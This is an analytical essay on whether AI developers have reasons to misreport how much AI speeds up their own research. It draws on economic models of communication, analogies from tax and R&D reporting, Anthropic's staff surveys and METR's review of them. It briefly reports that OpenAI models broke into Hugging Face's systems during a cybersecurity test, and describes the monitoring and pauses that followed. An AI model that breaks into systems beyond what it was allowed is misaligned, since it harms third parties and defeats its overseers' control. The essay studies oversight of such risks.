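Developers would have another reason to report a small contribution if governments could limit the pace of AI development, as some proposed laws would allow. An official deciding whether to slow a company down would likely ask how much AI was speeding up its research. If a rule applied only above a certain rate, the company would have a reason to report a rate just below it.

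However, a developer may also want such rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government action to help safety keep up with capabilities, alongside cooperation between companies. A developer may therefore have a motive to stress rapid progress when persuading lawmakers, but to play it down once a law applies to its own figures.

People suing a developer can quote its own warnings to argue that it knew its technology was dangerous, and an estimate showing rapid self-improvement could help them show that a later harm was foreseeable. But a developer that published a low estimate while its internal records showed a high one would give them even better evidence. Legal risk therefore probably encourages silence and vague wording more than a false low number.

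Competition also gives developers a reason to say little, because describing exactly where AI speeds up their research would show competitors where to invest. Anthropic allows itself to remove trade secrets and training methods from its public risk reports. In July it also stopped promising to show the full versions to all regular staff, though at least 200 employees still receive them. It explained that some information could be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely.

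The August 2026 risk report described a model, called only Model 2, that Anthropic was keeping for internal use. Mowshowitz thought it might be specialized for research, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. A company that wants to hide such an advantage may understate its acceleration or not publish a figure. Anthropic chose to disclose that the model existed and was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which is evidence against a policy of complete secrecy.

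Researchers may have a more personal reason to give AI less credit. Their reputations and pay depend on skills they spent years developing, and crediting AI with much of the work can imply that they contributed little. A scientist may also remember having the idea and forget how many alternatives a model tried before the idea worked. There is little direct evidence that these effects lower developers' estimates, and the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

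### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes admit a model has crossed a threshold even when doing so hurts the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have already reached the Critical level, a rating OpenAI had not given to any model.

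On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

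The wider response caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for its latest models. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and many other projects waited until staff moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered.

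Some of these burdens came from the Hugging Face incident and would have arisen even without a Critical rating. OpenAI began its two-week pause to strengthen its systems after the break-in. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI also applied the strictest security rules to work with it and extended monitoring to every use of the model with outside tools.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, only 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released it with additional safeguards, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

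Under its framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice it stopped some work, continued smaller experiments under stricter controls, and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It restarted the large training run on August 28, before it had formally declared the model Critical. The episode suggests that a Critical rating does restrict a developer, but burdens it much less than an indefinite halt would.

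Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the continuing overhead would slow research. If the 20% overhead applied to all of a developer's research computing and the developer could not buy more chips, the computing left for experiments would fall to about 83% of its former level, and the pace of research progress to about 92%. This probably overstates the effect, because much research computing is not the kind of model use that OpenAI monitors. An 8% slowdown would matter in a close race, but it is far smaller than the benefit many researchers believe they get from AI.

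### Why a research threshold is harder to admit

Outsiders could see the danger in the Astra case. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and independent testers could check whether Astra found security flaws. If OpenAI had denied that Astra could find them, a customer or government laboratory might soon have shown that the company was wrong. Evidence of research acceleration, however, mostly stays inside the developer, so nobody outside has the data to challenge a low estimate.

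Cybersecurity capability is also easier to judge than research acceleration. OpenAI can check whether a model produces a working attack on a protected system, but to measure research acceleration it has to estimate how much progress its staff would have made without the model. Honest analysts are more likely to disagree about that estimate, and managers who prefer one answer are more likely to find a credible argument for it.

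Safeguards against hacking and safeguards against automated research also affect a developer's business differently. OpenAI could block harmful hacking requests and still sell Astra for ordinary work, but a serious response to automated research may mean restricting the company's own use of a model to help build the next one. OpenAI accepted restrictions on its own research in August, which makes Astra a better counterexample than a case that affected only customers. But it accepted them to prevent break-ins, and could resume the research once it had secured its systems.

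Other developers have withheld models at a commercial cost. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and stressed that its safety framework did not require this. These decisions show that developers will give up some revenue when they see a danger, but they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the safeguard slowed its own research, since a company can keep using a model that it does not sell.

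The written consequences of crossing a research threshold mostly seem too mild to create a strong motive on their own. OpenAI's High level requires security that its leading models already need for other reasons, and Google can continue development after a model reaches its threshold. Anthropic would face a serious burden mainly if it were clearly ahead of everyone else or if its competitors had better safeguards. The exception is OpenAI's Critical level, where even a partial halt could mean losing weeks of research, but OpenAI can probably rule out that level for some time without a low estimate of AI's contribution.

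The consequences that a framework doesn't specify may be larger. No leading developer wants to be the first to announce that AI is rapidly improving itself and then have to explain why it is continuing. Whatever safeguards the framework requires, employees might object, governments might intervene, and competitors might use the announcement to recruit or to call for restrictions. Nobody has measured how much these concerns affect the people who decide what to report. They would matter most when the evidence was close to the framework's threshold, because a small change in an uncertain estimate could then remove the need for an announcement.

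## Whether opposite pressures cancel out: the economics of speaking to two audiences

A developer may have reasons both to exaggerate AI's contribution and to play it down. In economic models of communication, these opposite pressures produce a roughly accurate statement only if the balance between them depends on what is true and both audiences respond to the same statement. The second condition is doubtful for AI developers, because investors and safety frameworks tend to use different measures.

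### Speaking to one audience

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are free to make, don't bind the speaker and can't be checked. A developer's estimate of its own progress multiplier comes close, because it depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe. A company that misleads investors does risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but those risks are small if nobody can show that the estimate was wrong.

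In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a speaker who knows more than the listener and may want the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. They found that such a speaker reveals only the range the truth lies in.

Suppose a developer's progress multiplier is equally likely to be anything from 1x to 2x, and the developer always wants listeners to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Listeners would not believe an exact number because they would expect the developer to have raised it. But they could believe "below 1.3x" or "above 1.3x", and would guess 1.15x if told the first and 1.65x if told the second. A developer whose true figure is 1.2x would like them to believe 1.3x. It truthfully says "below 1.3x" because a guess of 1.15x is 0.15 below the figure it wants them to believe, while a guess of 1.65x would be 0.35 above it.

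This works only because the developer doesn't want to exaggerate too much. If it always preferred the highest possible estimate, it would say "above 1.3x" whatever the truth, and listeners would learn nothing. A company talking only to investors may be close to that position.

### One statement to two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, extended models of cheap talk to two listeners. One of their examples is a company that wants a high credit rating and modest wage demands from its union. In private, it would always tell the rating agency that profits were good and the union that they were bad, so neither should believe it. If it has to make one public statement to both, exaggerating to one would hurt it with the other, so both may have reason to believe what they hear.

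The same reasoning applies to a developer whose AI contribution is either high or low. Suppose that being believed "low" brings it no gain or loss. Being believed "high" loses it 6 through restrictions in either case, but gains it 10 from investors if the contribution is truly high and only 4 if it is truly low.

If the developer speaks to each audience privately, it will always tell investors that AI's contribution is high, because this gains it 10 if the contribution is high and 4 if it is low. It will always tell regulators that the contribution is low, to avoid losing 6. Both audiences will therefore ignore it and keep their prior opinions. If it instead makes one public statement to both, a developer whose AI contribution is high gains 4 overall by saying so, while one whose AI contribution is low would lose 2 by claiming it was high. Each does best by telling the truth, so both audiences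 can believe the statement.

The result depends on the numbers, as the table below shows. Each calculation is the gain from investors minus the cost of restrictions when both audiences believe "high."

| Situation | If the contribution is truly high | If it is truly low | What the developer wants to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | The truth |
| Investors reward exaggeration more | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Always "high" |
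| Restrictions cost more | 10 − 12 = −2 | 4 − 12 = −8 | Always "low" |
| Restrictions cost most when AI helps most | 10 − 12 = −2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | The opposite of the truth |
| The pressures are exactly equal | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 | No preference |

The last row is the case where the pressures cancel out. The developer then has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and a small change in either pressure would make it always say "high" or always say "low." A public statement is reliable only if the developer gains by saying "high" when it is true and loses by saying it when it is false.

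Investors may reward a true claim more than a false one, because a company whose research has sped up can show better models a year later, while one that exaggerated may disappoint its shareholders. But that difference matters less to an executive who plans to raise money or sell shares before the results arrive.

Restrictions may work in the wrong direction, because a rule that limits the use of AI in research does the most harm to the developer that AI helps most, as in the fourth row. If the restrictions are mild, as most in safety frameworks seem to be, a developer is more likely to be in the second row. Nobody has measured these gains and losses for any AI company, so the model can't show which row is closest to reality.

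Speaking in public can also make a developer less honest. Suppose a developer gains 3 units when a government security agency knows how much AI really contributes to its research, because the agency can then offer the right help. In private, the developer would tell the agency the truth. If investors are also listening, a developer whose AI contributes little gains 3 from honesty but 4 from investors by claiming a high contribution, so the agency can no longer rely on what it hears. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give the example of a reference letter whose writer knows that the candidate will read it.

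In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately is also honest with both together. This result depends on there being only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third and found cases in which private statements were informative but no public statement was believable. AI's contribution can take many values, so a public announcement isn't always better than confidential reports.

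In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second listener changed how speakers communicated. Speakers also conveyed more information in the games where the theory allowed for truthful statements. The experiment supports the general mechanism, though its participants were not executives preparing a share offering.

### When each audience gets a different measure

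The constraint on misreporting in the original example disappears if investors and regulators look at different figures. Suppose investors respond to code output per engineer, while a safety framework uses the progress multiplier. A developer whose AI contributes little can present its code output as impressive and its progress multiplier as modest. It gains 4 from investors and loses nothing to restrictions, compared with zero for giving both audiences the same honest answer.

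A developer with a high AI contribution would do the same and gain 10. The two measures therefore work like two private messages, and neither audience learns much about AI's contribution, even if both figures are accurate.

The comparison with private messages isn't perfect, because anyone can read both figures. If investors discounted a high code figure after seeing a low progress multiplier, or if lawmakers reacted to the code figure, some of the discipline would return. But the PitchBook analyst who cited Anthropic's code figure omitted even the company's own warning about it, so investors may not compare such figures with estimates made for a safety framework.

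There is a similar argument about corporate accounting. American companies report one profit figure to investors and another to the tax authorities, under different rules. *The Degradation of Reported Corporate Profits* argues that the freedom this gives managers has helped reduce the quality of both figures.

### Investors and competitors

Like regulators, competitors can discourage a company from exaggerating. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, studied a company that wants investors to think demand for its product is strong and a competitor to think it is weak. The company has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares. To raise 10, its owners must give up 10% of the company if investors expect it to be worth 100, but 20% if they expect it to be worth 50. But the competitor hears the same statement, and an optimistic one will lead it to produce more and drive down the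 price.

Raghunandan (2015) explains in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, a set of slides on Gigler's paper, that private statements to either audience are not credible because the company would always exaggerate demand to investors and understate it to the competitor. A public statement can be believable, but it can only place demand within a range, as in Sobel and Crawford's model. It also works only if the company needs a moderate amount of capital. If the company needs a great deal, it will exaggerate demand despite the competitor, and if it needs very little, it will understate demand despite the investors.

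In Gigler's model, the risk of helping a competitor can lead a company to disclose more, because the risk gives investors a reason to believe what the company tells them. Earlier theories treated this risk as a reason for companies to withhold information.

For AI developers, the amount of capital needed is probably the more worrying condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on outside investors, which pushes them toward exaggeration. Google can pay for much of its research from its other businesses, so by this reasoning competitors should have more influence on what it publishes. This is a prediction from the model, but many other differences between the companies could hide or reverse it.

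### What silence means

A developer can also decline to give a figure. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that an audience should treat silence as bad news. Their argument assumes, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, that people can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, so it does not concern cheap talk.

In a simple example, companies have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an auditor confirms any score a company publishes. If investors assume that a silent company is average, every company above 50 publishes its score. The silent companies then average 25, so every company above 25 publishes, and so on until only the lowest-scoring companies have nothing to gain from publishing.

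*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a company that is selling shares for the first time and presents audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An investor who follows the paper's argument would ask what other evidence the company could have shown and why it didn't.

The argument fails if publishing would hurt the developer, for instance by giving useful information to competitors. It also fails if the audience doesn't notice what is missing or if nobody can confirm the figure. An auditor could count lines of code but could not confirm a progress multiplier that way, so a developer's silence about its code output reveals more than its silence about overall progress.

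The audience must also be sure that the company knows the answer. If investors think there is an even chance that a company has no score to report, a company with a low score can hide among those that have none. In the example above, every company scoring below about 41 would stay silent, because investors would assume that a silent company scores about 41. AI developers may not know their progress multipliers, so outsiders can't easily tell ignorance from concealment.

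With two audiences, what counts as bad news depends on who is listening. A suspicious investor would take silence to mean that AI contributes little, while a suspicious regulator would take it to mean that AI contributes a lot. If both were suspicious, a silent developer in the original example would gain nothing from investors and lose 6 in restrictions. It would do better to speak honestly, which brings 4 if the contribution is high and zero if it is low.

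If both audiences are trusting, the result is the opposite. Investors may buy shares because they think a high contribution is reasonably likely, while regulators hold back because they want stronger evidence before acting. A silent developer then gains 10 or 4 and avoids the restrictions. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker in this position can prefer to reveal nothing even though an honest public statement would be believable. A statement too vague to change anyone's mind could have the same effect as silence.

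### Profits reported to shareholders and to tax authorities

Companies have long wanted to look profitable to shareholders and less profitable to tax collectors. Desai (2003), in *The Divergence between Book Income and Tax Income*, found that in 1998 US corporations with more than $250 million in assets reported 1.63 times as much profit in their financial accounts as on their tax returns.

Much of this gap had ordinary causes. Tax law let companies deduct equipment costs on a different schedule, exclude some foreign earnings, and deduct employees' gains on stock options. Desai estimated that these differences came to about $133 billion in 1998, which left $154 billion, more than half of the gap, unexplained. From 1986 to 1993, the known differences had accounted for nearly all of the gap.

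Desai concluded that companies' growing use of tax shelters was at least part of the reason. Inflated profits in the financial accounts were another possible cause, but did not seem to explain the whole pattern. Hanlon and Shevlin (2005) reviewed this and later research in *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income* and still considered the cause uncertain.

The gap in France was larger. In *Measurement Matters*, Aliprandi, François and colleagues (2025) used tax records for all French companies from 2014 to 2022 and found that profits in financial accounts were three to four times taxable profits. A company's accounting profit explained only 23.3% of the variation in taxable profit. The largest 0.1% of companies accounted for more than 60% of the total gap.

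One measure of profit can therefore be a very poor guide to another. However, lawmakers deliberately made the rules different, so neither study shows how much of the gap comes from distortion.

A few studies have examined cases where the same profit figure matters to both audiences. From 1987 to 1989, the United States charged some companies an extra 10% tax on the amount by which their accounting profits exceeded their taxable profits. Companies could have reduced this tax by reporting lower profits to shareholders. In *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, Richmond (2024) studied a sample of 845 companies, comparing those likely to face the tax with the others, and found no sign that they lowered their reported profits to reduce it.

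Earlier research had found a large response, but Richmond argues that the apparent tax avoidance was a return to normal, since companies with unusually low tax rates in one year tend to have more typical rates later. The new estimate is close to zero but imprecise, so a moderate response remains possible. Richmond attributes the result to managers caring more about impressing investors than about the tax. Such managers correspond to the developer that always says "high."

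Some managers will pay tax on profits that don't exist. Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* describes a study of 27 companies that corrected their accounts after US regulators accused them of fraud. They had paid about $320 million in tax on $3.36 billion of overstated earnings, partly because a gap between the profits they reported to investors and to tax authorities might have raised suspicion. These companies were not typical, but they show that a cost of about ten cents per overstated dollar does not always prevent exaggeration.

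A 2022 US law revived a tax on large companies' accounting profits. According to Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes*, only 15 public companies reported paying the tax in their 2024 filings, although Congress's forecasters had expected it to raise more than $34 billion that year. Companies may have found ways to avoid it, or the forecasters may have overestimated how many would owe it.

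Hanlon and Shevlin warn that using one profit figure for everything could also distort it in the opposite direction. If companies mainly used the figure to calculate their taxes, managers would try to keep it low. Investors would then stop relying on it and lose information they currently get from the separate accounts.

Tax reporting differs from AI estimates because it is not cheap talk. As Farrell and Gibbons point out, a company's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports, whatever the tax authority privately believes. Companies also calculate both kinds of profit under detailed rules, and tax inspectors can demand their records. AI developers have no common rules for calculating a progress multiplier. Their figures could therefore be easier to distort than profits, but the gap in corporate profits can't be used to estimate how much easier.

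### Relabeling expenses to reach a threshold

Evidence from China is closer to the problem of safety thresholds, because companies there received a large benefit for reporting research and development (R&D) spending that met a cutoff. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a program that cut the tax rate to 15% for companies that spent enough on R&D. After 2008, when the normal rate was 25%, small companies had to spend 6% of their sales on R&D, medium ones 4% and large ones 3%.

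Unusually large numbers of companies reported spending just enough to qualify. Small companies clustered at 6% but not at 3% or 4%, and the other groups clustered only at their own thresholds. Large foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster at 3% only after they lost those rates. This pattern is hard to explain without the tax cut.

Some of the extra research was real. To estimate how much was relabeled, Chen and colleagues looked at other administrative expenses, such as office equipment and business travel, which companies record in the same broad category as R&D. These expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. Among large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers modeled how companies choose between doing research and relabeling other costs, and estimated that 24.2% of reported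 R&D was relabeled.

Part of the drop may have innocent explanations. A company might have moved money from administration into real research, or checked its accounts more carefully and found research it had failed to count. An employee deciding whether an engineer's travel was a research expense could give the answer that helped the company without feeling dishonest.

Companies did not seem to manipulate their sales figures, although reporting lower sales would also have raised R&D as a share of sales. The tax authority had invoices from their business partners, which made false sales figures easier to catch. The distortion appeared in classification decisions that an auditor would have trouble proving wrong. Deciding whether a research advance came from AI, a human idea or more computing power is a similar judgment, with even less paperwork to check.

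The 24.2% estimate doesn't show how much AI developers might understate AI's contribution, because the Chinese companies had different incentives. The companies wanted to be above their threshold, whereas an AI developer may want to stay below its own. The companies also had one main audience for the figure and a clear financial reward, while the consequences of crossing an AI research threshold are often mild or uncertain.

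The method would also be difficult to copy. Chen and colleagues had records for about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year, enough to see a cluster form exactly where the tax rate changed. Only a few AI developers publish judgments about research automation, far too few to form a cluster. If one of them reported a figure just below its threshold, outsiders could not tell from the figure alone whether the developer had understated it or measured it correctly.

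## How pressure can enter surveys and decisions about credit

To estimate AI's contribution, a developer often starts by asking its own staff. The company chooses whom to ask, how to word the question, which answers to offer, which replies to query and how to summarize the results. Each choice can move the published figure up or down, even if everyone is honest. The best-documented example is the survey that Anthropic used to judge Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because METR later saw the questions and learned how Anthropic had handled the answers.

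### Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of the two thresholds in its policy at the time. It had built a set of research tasks to test this, but the model did so well on most of them that the tasks could no longer show it fell short. According to the model's system card, Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a rule-out survey, a staff survey used as evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold.

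Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the result as 0 of 16. It had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold.

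The choice of respondents probably lowered the estimates. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of Claude, but this time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure roles. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100%, meaning they did twice as much work, which Anthropic described as more modest than in the earlier surveys. Part of that difference may be due to the change in respondents rather than the model's abilities.

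### What METR found in the questions

In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it wrote under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The review covered Anthropic's February risk report, where the survey was again the main evidence.

Staff could see how their answers would be used. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic associated with the threshold, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. METR did not think stating the purpose was inappropriate, but found it plausible that the title and opening made people somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the level out. The most important question also appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which could have encouraged low answers.

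METR rated these as minor issues. Five of the 16 people gave a high answer at first despite the wording, so its influence can't have been overwhelming. Some employees may also have had the opposite motive, because rating the model highly could help bring about stronger safeguards if they wanted them.

The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which it had defined as a probability above 50%. That report would be accurate, but it would not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

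METR also doubted that staff could predict how much a model they had not used for long would improve with better tools. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with the company's standard tools but 427 times faster with experimental ones. An employee who had seen only the first result would have had little reason to expect the second.

Even perfect answers would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because the survey asked about replacing researchers, not about speeding up research. METR gave the example of AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. Such a system could speed up progress enormously but still be unable to replace the researchers who direct it.

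### The follow-ups and the missing answer

Anthropic had good reason to question some of the high answers. Several of the five people had also given replies that seemed inconsistent with them, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But METR noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It rated the issue as minor and had no reason to expect that these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

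The 11 people who gave low answers did not get the same scrutiny. Someone who mistakenly thought the question was about replacing a senior researcher might have answered "unlikely," and nobody would have discovered the mistake.

Suppose that, after careful thought, four of 16 people would say yes and 12 no, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count would show six yeses, three of them mistaken. Following up with only those six people would remove the three mistakes and leave three yeses. Following up with everyone would also correct the one mistaken no, giving the correct total of four. In this example, the one-sided follow-up comes closer to the truth than no follow-up, but it can only lower the total.

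One of the five people never directly answered the question Anthropic meant to ask. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Its summary of the survey did not mention the follow-ups. The summary also left out that the question had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, and this omission made the result look slightly stronger.

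In its original review, METR rated the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It proposed saying that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and that one had not answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped the criticism from an updated version of the review.

The correction changes the count by at most one, but it matters because a unanimous result seems like strong evidence. Even an actual 0 of 16 would have been weaker evidence than that. If one in six of all technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

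METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Based only on the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

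Most of the flaws would have made the model look less capable, as one would expect from a company trying to stay below a threshold. But they could equally have come from staff who already believed the model fell short and designed the survey with that answer in mind. Anthropic published the original 11, three and two answers in the system card and showed METR the questions, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to hide them. It also admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model." In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

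### The survey on Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview and did not follow up with any of them. The table compares the two surveys.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or gave it a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
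| Gave a lower answer | 11 | 13 |
| Staff whom Anthropic questioned again | 5 | 0 |
| Yes answers in the headline result | 0 | 5 |

Staff's first answers hardly changed between the two models, with 31% saying yes for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. But the number of yeses in the headline results rose from zero to five, which on its own would suggest that staff had become much more impressed. The groups were too small to show whether opinion had really shifted, and the answer options may have differed, but the decision to follow up still affected the headline more than any change in first answers did.

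Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers for Mythos Preview, as it had for Opus 4.6. That was a reasonable guess about the five high answers. But Anthropic had not followed up on low answers in either survey, so it had no similar basis for predicting how a conversation might have raised the total.

This time Anthropic relied less on the survey and based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The officer did not think the model was close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. Relying on one informed person avoids the problems of a badly worded question, but it gives reviewers no count of answers to check.

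### Why people may overestimate their own speed

Answers to Anthropic's replacement surveys probably skewed low, but answers to questions about productivity, such as the one behind the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, are more likely to be too high. The best-known evidence is METR's early-2025 trial, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares what people expected from AI with what happened. The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterward they still estimated a 20% saving, although their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. These outside experts were not reporting on their own work for an employer, so people can overestimate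 AI's help without pressure from a company.

Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to time spent reviewing, debugging and integrating AI-generated code. Programmers easily notice when a model writes code in seconds, but find it harder to keep track of the many minutes they spend fixing it. This could explain why they still felt faster at the end.

People do not always misjudge AI's effect on their work in the same direction. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers completed a simple task 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%. In a study of AI tools that write up medical appointments, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought they were spending less time on documentation, but overall their impressions were not associated with the measured change. A developer therefore can't correct its staff survey by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer.

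Survey questions can also bias results upward. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI makes them more productive, those who noticed no effect and those whom AI slowed down can only disagree. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, warns that positively worded questions can hide harm in this way. People may also give the answer they think others want to hear. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) acknowledges this risk in its own survey, where about 95% of participants reported a productivity gain.

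Across studies of AI-assisted programming, *Vibe Coding* (2026) found the largest gains in reports from users and vendors and the smallest in independent measurements, with the extremes about 70 percentage points apart. The studies looked at different tools, tasks and measures of productivity, so bias can't explain the whole difference. METR also noted that surveys tend to find larger gains than field experiments do, but found it hard to tell how much the surveys exaggerate.

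These errors may persist in people's memories. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR considered this broadly consistent with what the programmers in its first trial believed at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The two groups did different work, so AI may really have helped the survey respondents. But a developer that asks staff how much AI's help has grown is relying on two uncertain estimates, one of the past and one of the present.

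METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, which could have made the answers more accurate or too low. Alternatively, AI may have helped less with their work. METR leaned weakly toward the first explanation. Employees of an AI developer could be influenced to report larger gains, since they build the tools and may own shares in the company. METR has recommended running the same kind of survey inside major AI companies, which would show whether their staff give different answers.

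### Why the 2025 slowdown no longer describes current tools

The first trial used data from February to June 2025. During that year, more programmers adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can do much more of a task by themselves. METR (2025) had already considered the trial's finding that people judge AI's help poorly more robust than its finding that AI slowed them down.

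METR's second trial included ten of the original 16 programmers. Its estimates pointed to a speedup instead, but they were imprecise. The uncertainty range ran from 38% less time with AI to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the 47 new recruits. The range for the original slowdown was 2% to 39%.

The second trial probably understated the speedup, because it often left out the work that AI helped with most. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers worked on other tasks while an agent was running, so they had trouble recording how long each task took.

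TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to make much shorter. This supports METR's concern, because people were most likely to leave out tasks of this kind. It also suggests that programmers could partly predict which tasks AI would help with, even though they had estimated the total benefit poorly.

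Enthusiasts who refuse to work without AI drop out of trials, but they may be especially willing to answer surveys about it, so surveys may instead underrepresent people who are less enthusiastic. METR noted that the people who completed its 2026 survey may have been those who had thought a lot about the topic or had unusual views on using AI. A trial and a survey of the same profession could therefore produce very different estimates even if every participant described their own work accurately.

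METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that more recent models were causing a material speedup, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. The earlier finding of a slowdown therefore does not show that developers' current claims are false.

### Who gets credit for a discovery

A developer also has to decide which discoveries to credit to AI. Anthropic faced this question with Mythos Preview because its measure of general capabilities had begun rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the improvements it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly.

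Anthropic considered these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The conclusion is plausible because the researchers had only earlier, weaker models to help them. But they were assessing AI's part in their own achievements, and a researcher might forget a model's useful suggestion or regard it as minor.

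During the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, some people claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became harder to say who deserved the credit once Anthropic considered the full timeline.

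Anthropic acknowledged that its focus on positive claims introduced some selection bias. It did not describe a similar search for discoveries that people had credited to themselves without realizing how much AI had contributed. Such cases would be harder to find because there is no overlooked human contributor to object.

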